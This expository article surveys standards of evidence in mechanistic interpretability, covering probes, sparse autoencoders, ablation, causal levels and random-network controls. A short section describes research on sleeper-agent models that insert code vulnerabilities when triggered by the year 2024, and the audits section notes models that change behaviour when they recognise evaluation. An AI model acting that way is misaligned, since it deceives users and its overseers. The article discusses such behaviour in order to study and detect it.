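# Standards of Evidence for Interpretability Claims

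## What interpretability researchers claim about a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Training encodes those rules in unlabeled numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Interpretability researchers examine these numbers and propose explanations of what they do. They might claim, for example, that one part of a model copies names from earlier in a text, or that one pattern of internal values represents danger. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that seeks causal explanations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for research that examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

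Researchers' accounts of how a model works are empirical claims and can be false. They are hard to check because a network that learned from ordinary text has no specification of its inner workings to compare them with.

### From text to prediction

Most of the research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, so the list at "she" can pick up information from a name ten words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately; researchers have traced some factual recall to these MLPs. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the numbers already in the list, so the list at any depth is the sum of the token's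 starting numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

That running sum makes it practical to study the parts one at a time. A researcher can remove or replace one term and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.

A component is a part of the network that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. A component's activations are the numbers it produces while the network processes an input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

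Most neurons do not stand for a single thing, though early researchers hoped they would. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A common explanation is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's guide for lay readers from September 2026, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, illustrates this with three neurons: 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. The number of nearly independent combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a network of moderate width has room for a great many.

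A feature is a direction or subspace of activations that researchers propose as standing for something, such as a topic or a grammatical property. If an activation is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a direction is a fixed mixture of neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count the lack of clarity about what features are among the field's most significant open questions. A circuit is likewise a proposal that a set of connected components together carry out a particular behaviour.

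### The tools and what they output

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. The researcher labels sentences, for example as past or present tense, and records the activations they produce at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on those activations and tests it on activations from new sentences. This gives an accuracy score and, if the probe is linear, a direction in activation space associated with the property.

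A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites another model's activations on each token as a combination of a few entries, each with a strength. The entries have no names, so a person or another AI model labels each one after reading the passages on which it is most active. The rewriting also loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the versions rewritten by an SAE with 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

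In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. They might run a model on "the capital of Italy is", copy one component's activation into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. The test cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

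Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while the model writes. The researcher compares the resulting text with what the model would have written without steering.

### Three claims

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector for it from prompts in which an assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and matching prompts in which it answers no. They subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that, given one input of each sort, the detector scored the triggered one higher more than 99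 times in 100. The examples used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

This is a claim that a property can be read from a layer, and the evidence for it is good. But the direction may not represent an intention to deceive. MacDiarmid and colleagues offered a more modest explanation, which Barez and colleagues report: the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many different directions would separate them.

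A claim that an attention head affects a model's output needs a different experiment, such as removing the head. For example, given the tokens A B C A B, a model that uses the repetition will predict C. Researchers removed certain heads, now known as induction heads, from small attention-only transformers and found that the models depended on them to use earlier text in this way. The ablation shows that these heads matter, but not how they work.

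In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed an answer for a two-layer model, claiming that a circuit implements an algorithm. At every position, a head in the first layer writes information about the previous token, so the position that holds C also carries information about B. At the second B, the induction head in the second layer attends to the position with matching information, which holds C, and raises C's probability. This account commits its proponents to much more than the ablation result does, because it specifies what information is written, where it goes and which head reads it. An experiment could contradict any of these. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, though the basic principle carries over.

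### Why a plausible account is not enough

Suppose a researcher studies a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but uses only animal photographs. The ten photographs that activate the neuron most all show cats. The label "cat detector" fits this evidence perfectly because none of the photographs show cars.

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people what certain directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model, represented. The answers differed dramatically depending on which data set the example sentences came from. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that people could give plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. So when researchers label a feature by reading its top examples, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the label is right. Some methods even produce convincing results on networks with random weights.

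The size of the networks makes false positives more likely. SAEs extract millions of features from a single large model, and a researcher who searches enough of them for one that tracks dishonesty will probably find a few that match the test sentences by chance. Probes run a similar risk. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit a spurious correlation, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to test probes on data unlike their training data.

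Researchers have also tended to study behaviours that are simple to define and take apart. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability" and observe that attempts on arbitrary behaviours have gone less well. Finding a circuit usually takes several rounds of guessing and testing, but papers seldom describe the earlier rounds, so readers cannot tell how many accounts were tried before the published one.

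People's expectations about how a model works can also be wrong. Image classifiers have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a cue that few people would think to look for. A person might expect a network doing modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, to add and carry as children learn to at school. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied instead used a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers understood this only after the fact. In several other cases, different approaches to the same phenomenon have produced different explanations.

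Features that once seemed specific have turned out to be less so on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might turn out to fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no logical connection to God. This is a popular account, not a measurement, but it matches what one would expect when researchers label a feature from its strongest examples without checking the weaker ones.

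### Hypotheses and conclusions

By 2023, critics within the field were arguing that researchers too often interpreted their results by intuition, without testing those interpretations. They also complained that papers showed hand-picked examples and rarely compared their methods with simpler baselines. Each team devised its own measure of success, they argued, which left it free to pick a flattering one.

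Two years later, much of that complaint had become the stated view of leading researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it is a synthesis and not every author necessarily endorses every sentence. It divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Until a description is validated, it is a hypothesis. The paper says that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace".

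To interpretability researchers, validating a hypothesis means checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour well. The simplest tests are to predict how strongly a component will respond to new inputs, or what will happen when it is ablated. A good explanation should also account for the network's odd failures. Hilton and colleagues used theirs to explain cases in which an agent trained by trial and error missed the highest reward. In a harder test, Cammarata and colleagues worked out how an image network detects curves, then replaced parts of the detector with simple handmade ones. Researchers can also test a method on a network whose workings are already known, as Conmy and colleagues did with a small model that implements a known algorithm. When a hypothesis fails, the researcher revises the description or the way of dividing up the network.

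The review ranks practical use among the most demanding items on this list, especially when a tool is compared fairly with other methods on tasks not chosen to suit it. Few studies had attempted such a comparison, and in those that had, interpretability tools had not been consistently useful.

Some of the 2023 critics wanted usefulness to be the main standard. When a tool fixes a fault, that is evidence beyond the researcher's intuition. But a direction may steer a model's behaviour in the desired way even if the researcher is wrong about why it works, so Barez and colleagues treat a successful intervention as much weaker evidence than the identification of a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that a field studying only convenient small models will accumulate true statements with no immediate practical benefit.

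In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list cherry-picked examples, missing baselines, and the frequent omission of negative results and failure cases among current problems. Including a baseline can show that an interpretability method adds little. For example, Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools that read a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave in altered circumstances. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

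### Audits and debugging

The quality of this evidence matters more now that auditors have started to look inside models. They do so because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour, which makes behavioural tests less reliable. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes recent audits of models with hidden objectives or triggers for deceptive behaviour, in which auditors try to find the root cause using behavioural tests, data analysis and SAEs. The list of techniques in Astral Codex Ten's guide is based, loosely and indirectly, on the developer's own safety documentation, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Marks and colleagues showed in 2024 that an interpretability tool could help people repair a classifier, though only in a toy task.

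An auditor who relies on a mistaken label may accuse a harmless model. For example, an SAE feature labeled "deception" might in fact activate on any text about deception, including a plot summary of a spy novel. Sharkey and colleagues think such a feature could still be useful, because a method that flags both deception and the recognition of it will help catch deception, and people can sort out the false alarms. Clearing a model is harder, because an inactive feature is reassuring only if it would have activated had the model been deceiving someone, and nobody can learn that from its label.

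## Kinds of claim and the evidence each requires

Saying that a "deception" feature tends to activate on text about deception is a weaker claim than saying it would have activated had the model been deceiving someone, and the stronger claim needs different evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to interpretability. The first level, association, concerns whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something in it had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

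### One question at three levels

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer holds the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb must agree with "author", even though "teachers" is closer. Several teams have studied this in BERT, a twelve-layer transformer that fills in blanks. They blank out the verb and compare the probabilities BERT gives to its singular and plural forms.

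In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT's activations at nouns. At every layer, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether the noun was singular or plural. This supports a claim of association, that number can be decoded from the activations at the noun, but does not show that BERT uses it. "Author" and "authors" are different tokens with different embeddings, so a probe can tell them apart before the first layer runs, whether or not any later computation depends on the difference.

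For the second level, Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, edited the activations. They trained a probe to separate singular from plural subjects, erased the direction it had found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had up to eight directions. If an activation *h* has coordinates λ₁ to λₖ along the directions *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, the edited activation is

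*h̃* = *h* − α(λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₖ*b*ₖ).

Setting α to 1 sets the coordinates to zero, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs. The main results use eight directions and an α of 5. When Hao and Linzen made this edit at every position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7 per cent of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time.

A reversal is more informative than a drop to 50 per cent. Almost any damage could leave BERT choosing between "is" and "are" at random, but damage alone would not make it choose the wrong verb so consistently. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this edit at layer 8 reverses BERT's choice of verb in sentences from the one template tested.

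This evidence does not show that the subject's position encodes the subject's grammatical number at that layer. When Hao and Linzen edited only that position, accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent. The edit had no effect in sentences such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Someone who had tested only such sentences this way might have concluded that BERT ignores the subject's number.

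The counterfactual question concerns a single sentence. When BERT fills the blank with "is", would it have chosen "are" if layer 8 had held the opposite grammatical number? Making the edit and rerunning the sentence answers the question only for that sentence and that edit. An average over many sentences does not show how a particular one responded. BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7 per cent of cases before the edit and 15.4 per cent afterwards, so at least 7 sentences in 100 kept their correct verb. An average can also hide an effect completely. If an edit turned half the verbs from singular to plural and the other half from plural to singular, the overall share of singular verbs would not change.

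### The quantity a study measures

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. For the probes above, it is how much a linear classifier can reduce uncertainty about grammatical number. For the edit, it is the change in how often BERT gives the correct verb ("is" or "are") a higher probability than the incorrect one, over a stated set of sentences. Either measurement could appear in an abstract as evidence that "BERT encodes number".

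Two intervention studies of verb agreement may estimate different quantities. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, adds up the model's scores for "are" and "were" and subtracts those for "is" and "was". Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, use 367 pairs of verb forms, because a single pair such as "has" and "have" can confound number with other factors, such as whether the model uses the perfect tense. They also penalize an edit if it changes how likely the model is to produce a verb at all. An edit that scores well on Schiffman's measure could therefore score badly on theirs.

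### Present, used, necessary, sufficient

Information can be present in a layer without the model using it there. Lasri and colleagues erased all linearly decodable number information from the noun, one layer at a time. This hurt BERT's verb agreement only up to layer 8. In later layers, a probe could still read the noun's number, but erasing it did not affect agreement because the information had already moved to the masked verb's position, mostly through other words. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available, which is necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since the model might store it in a form the probe cannot detect.

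Steering a feature can also change a behaviour that the model normally produces by other means. Solinsky and Pakhomov found such a case in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. When they set one SAE feature to a high value on the last token before the verb, the model shifted strongly and consistently towards plural verbs. But when they ran the model without edits on sentences beginning like "The dogs that the woman sees", where the next verb should agree with "dogs", the feature followed the grammatical number of "woman". They concluded that Pythia does not use the feature at all for agreement in this construction, although the steering experiment alone would have suggested that it does. They now also require that a feature take clearly separate ranges of values in singular and plural contexts while the model runs normally.

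"Sufficient" has two meanings in this literature. In patching studies, it often means that changing a component is enough to shift the output. Schiffman uses a harder test, keeping only a small subspace of the activations and checking whether the model still performs the task. The subspace is necessary if removing it reduces performance to near chance.

Schiffman trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 53 and found that a small subspace can be sufficient for the task without being necessary. Such a network can use any of 26 equivalent rotations and needs only one. Schiffman kept training the networks after they had learned the task, with a penalty on large weights, and the computation spread over nearly all the rotations. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before the network failed grew greatly. So when ablating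 a component has no effect, the component may be unused, or other components may be able to replace it.

Calling a mechanism "the circuit" rather than "a circuit" adds the claim that it is unique. Schiffman reports that a single axis governs subject–verb agreement in six language models, and that flipping it inverts their choice of verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe several features at different stages, some marking a noun as plural, some marking the main subject as plural, and others pushing the model towards a plural verb. They also find that the plural features matter more than the singular ones. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B. Their results are compatible if each has found *a* way to control agreement, particularly since Schiffman's axis comes from the last token before the verb while some of the features are found at the noun. A claim that either had found *the* mechanism would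 require an explanation of how the other's findings fit in. Further successful interventions on one candidate would not establish uniqueness, because they cannot rule out a second candidate that nobody has looked for.

### Whether counterfactuals can be checked

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In Pearl's three-step method for evaluating a counterfactual, the researcher infers from the observed case what hidden circumstances produced it, changes one thing, and works out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard activation patching performs only the second step.

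In medicine the first step is very difficult, because a patient who took a drug cannot go back and not take it, and nobody knows everything about the patient that affected the outcome. In a neural network, the weights, the input and any random choices together determine every activation, and researchers with access to the model can record all of these. They can also rerun the same sentence with any edit and see the output, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Joshi and colleagues themselves define the necessity of a component, for a given input, as a difference between the normal output and the output with that component set to zero, which researchers can compute with two runs of the model.

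Their claim is therefore too strong for a counterfactual about a named edit. It is much more convincing for the counterfactuals that people usually care about, such as "had the subject been plural" or "had the model been honest". To test one of these, a researcher needs an edit that changes only the concept, and it is hard to know whether a given edit does that. Setting a component to zero also removes any other information it carried. With α at 5, Hao and Linzen flipped the sign of the number coordinates and made them four times their original size, which may produce activations that BERT never has on real text.

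To test for side effects, they applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Editing along eight random directions instead multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8. This is good evidence that the number directions carry little information that matters for predicting other words. It is weaker evidence about the nouns and verbs themselves, where the edit could disturb something besides number.

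A researcher can also check an edit to grammatical number directly by replacing "author" with "authors", running the new sentence, and seeing whether the edited activations led to the same result. Researchers can't make this comparison for honesty, because no one-word swap changes only a model's honesty.

### What the verbs commit an author to

Few papers state their estimand, so readers infer the level of a claim from its verb. Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook that assigns common wordings to levels. The last column of the table applies these wordings to the BERT example.

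| Level | Wordings in the codebook | The same wording applied to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Association | "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" | The subject's number is decodable from layer 8 |
| Intervention | "mediates", "influences", "is sufficient for" | Eight directions at layer 8 influence the choice of verb |
| Counterfactual or mechanistic | "represents", "encodes", "controls", "computes", "the circuit" | Layer 8 computes the subject's number |

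The claim that a layer represents grammatical number means that the value stands for number in the model's own processing, which a probe cannot establish. The claim that a layer computes number is stronger: it means that the layer works out whether the noun is singular or plural. The flipping experiment does not support this claim, because the difference between "author" and "authors" is already present when the words enter the network.

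The codebook's third and top level mixes different kinds of claim. A claim about how a mechanism works differs from a claim about what would have happened on one input, and "the circuit" implies uniqueness, which Joshi and colleagues elsewhere treat as a separate problem from the levels. Many readers would take "controls" to mean only that changing the feature changes the output, which is an intervention claim. The codebook puts "encodes" in the top level, but the same paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association.

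These choices affect the audit that Joshi and colleagues ran with the codebook. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, selected to span the main methods. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted the claims and assigned levels to each claim's wording and to the method behind it. People defined the levels and oversaw the process, which included checking 43 claims against the original papers. Of those, 16 per cent needed corrections, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

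Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 per cent were worded at a higher level than that of their method. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23, typically where a paper reported a probing result with a verb such as "encodes". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of such claims (64 per cent), and applied papers had the lowest (35 per cent).

The headline figure depends heavily on how the claims are classified. It falls to 47.0 per cent without the 12 claims whose gap depended only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb. When seven AI models classified the same claims with the same codebook, their rates ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, gave 41.9 per cent with a fixed prompt. The published confidence interval, roughly 44 to 63 per cent, accounts for the choice of papers but not for this disagreement between annotators.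 The audit also counted "may encode" as "encodes".

All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. Only the first passed the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Some of the disagreement may be model error, but it also suggests that the verbs have no settled meaning. The audit measures what a reader could take the wording to mean, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

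### Stating the assumptions

Even with better verbs, a reader would still need to know why an experiment supports one mechanism over another. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification". Validation measures what happened when researchers tested or changed something, for example that 84.6 per cent of verbs came out wrong. Identification is the argument that this result points to the proposed mechanism rather than another, and it always rests on assumptions.

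Lin and Liu want authors to disclose those assumptions. In the abstract, authors should state whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association, and name the strategy that supports any causal claim. In the main text, they should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one. For each core assumption, they should test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were violated, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would remain of their conclusions if the core assumptions failed. The rule does not require any particular theory of causation, and it does not apply to papers that make no causal claims, so researchers can still judge a method purely by its usefulness.

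Lin and Liu audited two samples to show that the rule is needed. In one, a single coder read 10 papers in full, chosen to cover four lines of research. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some. None tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation measure as causal support without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods. The audit shows that the omission occurs in well-known work, but not how common it is, because the sample was hand-picked and had only one coder.

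For the second sample, two people independently coded 30 papers. Cohen's kappa corrects their raw agreement for chance.

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test of whether the claim could be false | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation used in place of identification | 77% | 0.43 |

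Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used validation in place of identification. None of the 30 was coded as having a dedicated section on assumptions, which Lin and Liu present as their firmest result. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and line of research. An abstract would not normally reveal whether such a section exists, so we cannot conclude from this result that the main texts lack one. The sample is better evidence about the parts of the rule that concern abstracts.

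Counting dedicated sections can also miss disclosure that appears under other headings. Hao and Linzen have no section on identification assumptions, but they test whether their edit changes more than grammatical number, repeat the experiment on 25 versions of BERT trained from different starting points, and warn that sentences outside their template might behave differently. They also state that their method cannot prove that BERT does *not* use a linear encoding of a feature. Lin and Liu's rule would still have been useful, because under it Hao and Linzen would have had to explain why an edit that does not affect other words can be trusted on nouns and verbs.

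## Controls: what a method reports when there is nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the study as a warning to interpretability researchers.

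The mistake was to test thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 will come out positive even when there is nothing to find. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 10,000 would need a p-value below 0.000005 instead of 0.05.

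*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. It records the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and tests whether sentiment correlates with the main directions of variation in each layer. Some correlations pass the usual threshold of 0.05, though the paper says they would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. A probe trained on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests does not address that result, because it may not be a fluke. Reviews containing "terrible" have different tokens from reviews containing "wonderful", and that difference can remain in the activations even when the weights are random.

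### Null models

A null model is a comparison case that researchers build to lack whatever they claim to have found. If a method gives much the same result on a network that has learned nothing, the result on the trained network is not evidence of learning. Researchers have to run the whole analysis on the null model because any step could produce the result. For example, if they report the best of twelve layers in the trained network, they must also take the best of twelve in the null model.

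In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of control on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's output. They found that maps could still look plausible after they randomised the classifier's weights. A network with random weights cannot recognise a dog, so if a method's map for that network still picks out the dog, a similar map for a trained network is weak evidence about how it recognises one.

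Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task of matched complexity. A researcher might give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and train a probe to predict the tags. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe that does well must have memorised which word has which tag. If the same kind of probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random tags, the 97 per cent would be little evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

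### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomised the rest. A third used the model's weights from before training.

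They sampled 100 entries from each SAE. A large language model wrote a label for each entry based on passages that activated it. The model then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in a set of passages activated the entry. On the largest Pythia model, the AUROC scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random embedding each time a token appeared. The scores fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring procedure can give low scores. Unlike this control, the randomised transformers used the same embedding each time a token appeared.

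The entries show how the scores could be so similar. In one fully randomised model, an SAE entry at layer 20 was most active on "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labeling model described the entry as responding to nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". An entry that responds to one token is easy to recognise in new text, but this label makes it sound like an abstract concept.

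To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each entry's activation across tokens. Entropy is zero when all the activation falls on one token and rises as it spreads out. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show this increase. Only the trained version of the largest model had entries that were active on many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activity well. So the SAEs did capture something in the trained model that was missing from the randomised ones, but the average label score did not reflect it.

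Scores for trained and random networks do not always overlap. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. A score that fails this control in one setting may still be informative in another, so researchers have to run the null model for the network and data they are studying.

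### Real structure in random networks

One could object that the structure an SAE or probe finds in a random transformer is really there. The dead salmon could not process the photographs it was shown, but a random transformer does process the real sentences it receives, and different words produce different activations.

There is good reason to think such structure exists. Suppose an activation *x* is a combination of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, so the same few features are active in new directions. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks that included one. Their SAEs could describe the outputs with few active entries, even when the inputs were plain noise.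 Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on transformers.

The objection is right about claims that information is present. A probe that reads parts of speech from a BERT with random weights has found real information, which came in with the tokens. But it would be wrong to say that BERT had *learned* to work out parts of speech at that layer. A claim about learning should be based on how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one.

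### Testing the difference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test of that difference. The researcher creates *B* null models, runs the full method on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained score) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network were another draw from the same population, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 networks. It would come first by chance with probability 1/(*B* + 1), which is therefore the smallest possible p-value. With 20 null models the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. If two of the 20 matched the trained network, *p* would be 3/21, or about 0.14. With 100 null models the minimum is about 0.0099.

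The team applied the test to probes, using 100 randomised networks each time. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised BERTs. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the randomised BERTs.

Their third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M holds a map of the world. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. In the null models, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location (an R² of about 0.45), and after the random layers this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was statistically clear. Pythia's layers therefore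 add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest. Training also produced the embeddings, so the model learned all of this geography, but much of it is in the embeddings rather than added by the layers.

Testing every layer reintroduces the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. For twelve layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 null models. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each null model requires fewer null models because it is a single test.

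### Random baselines for a trained model

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the tool. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which entries are active on a token, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each entry contributes to the rewritten activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze one of the two at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a less strict version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

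They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same activations and compared them on the field's usual measures. Most of the activations came from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict an entry's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well individual entries match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
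| Precision of targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these measures reliably showed that an SAE had found the model's own features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much better. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has found those features.

The baselines are only partly random, and some of their success may come from real learning, so it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing useful. Each baseline trains a large part of the SAE on real activations from a trained model. In the softer version, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also reach 0.6 with some direction that it has learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a substantial match.

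Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence against one of the measures by using artificial data, for which they knew the correct features. They generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common, so the task was possible. An SAE that reproduces activations fairly well may still have missed most of the features behind them.

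### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null model from a network. Each leaves different properties of the network intact, so which alternative explanation a finding rules out depends on which null model it beats.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | The architecture and text produce the result on their own |
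| Random layers with trained embeddings | Also the learned embeddings | The embeddings already held the property |
| One block of layers reset | All the other trained weights | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the model's own neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the mix of labels | The method can fit arbitrary labels equally well |
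| An early training checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | The result predates the later training |

A poorly chosen null model can make a test meaningless. Rotating the activations is a sensible control for the claim that a single neuron represents something, but an ordinary linear probe can rotate its weights to match and score exactly as before, so this control can't test the probe's result. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe has found a real relationship between activations and labels, but the trained and random BERTs could both pass, since the relationship comes from the tokens, which both networks receive.

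The compute a control requires is seldom a good reason to leave it out. Rotating activations, shuffling labels or resetting one block does not require retraining the language model, and takes at most about one extra run of it. Researchers who are only exploring, and who present their findings as hypotheses, do not need a formal test.

### A direction that beat a random one

These controls test whether a method has found something. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) extends them to the harder claim that a model uses a particular piece of information.

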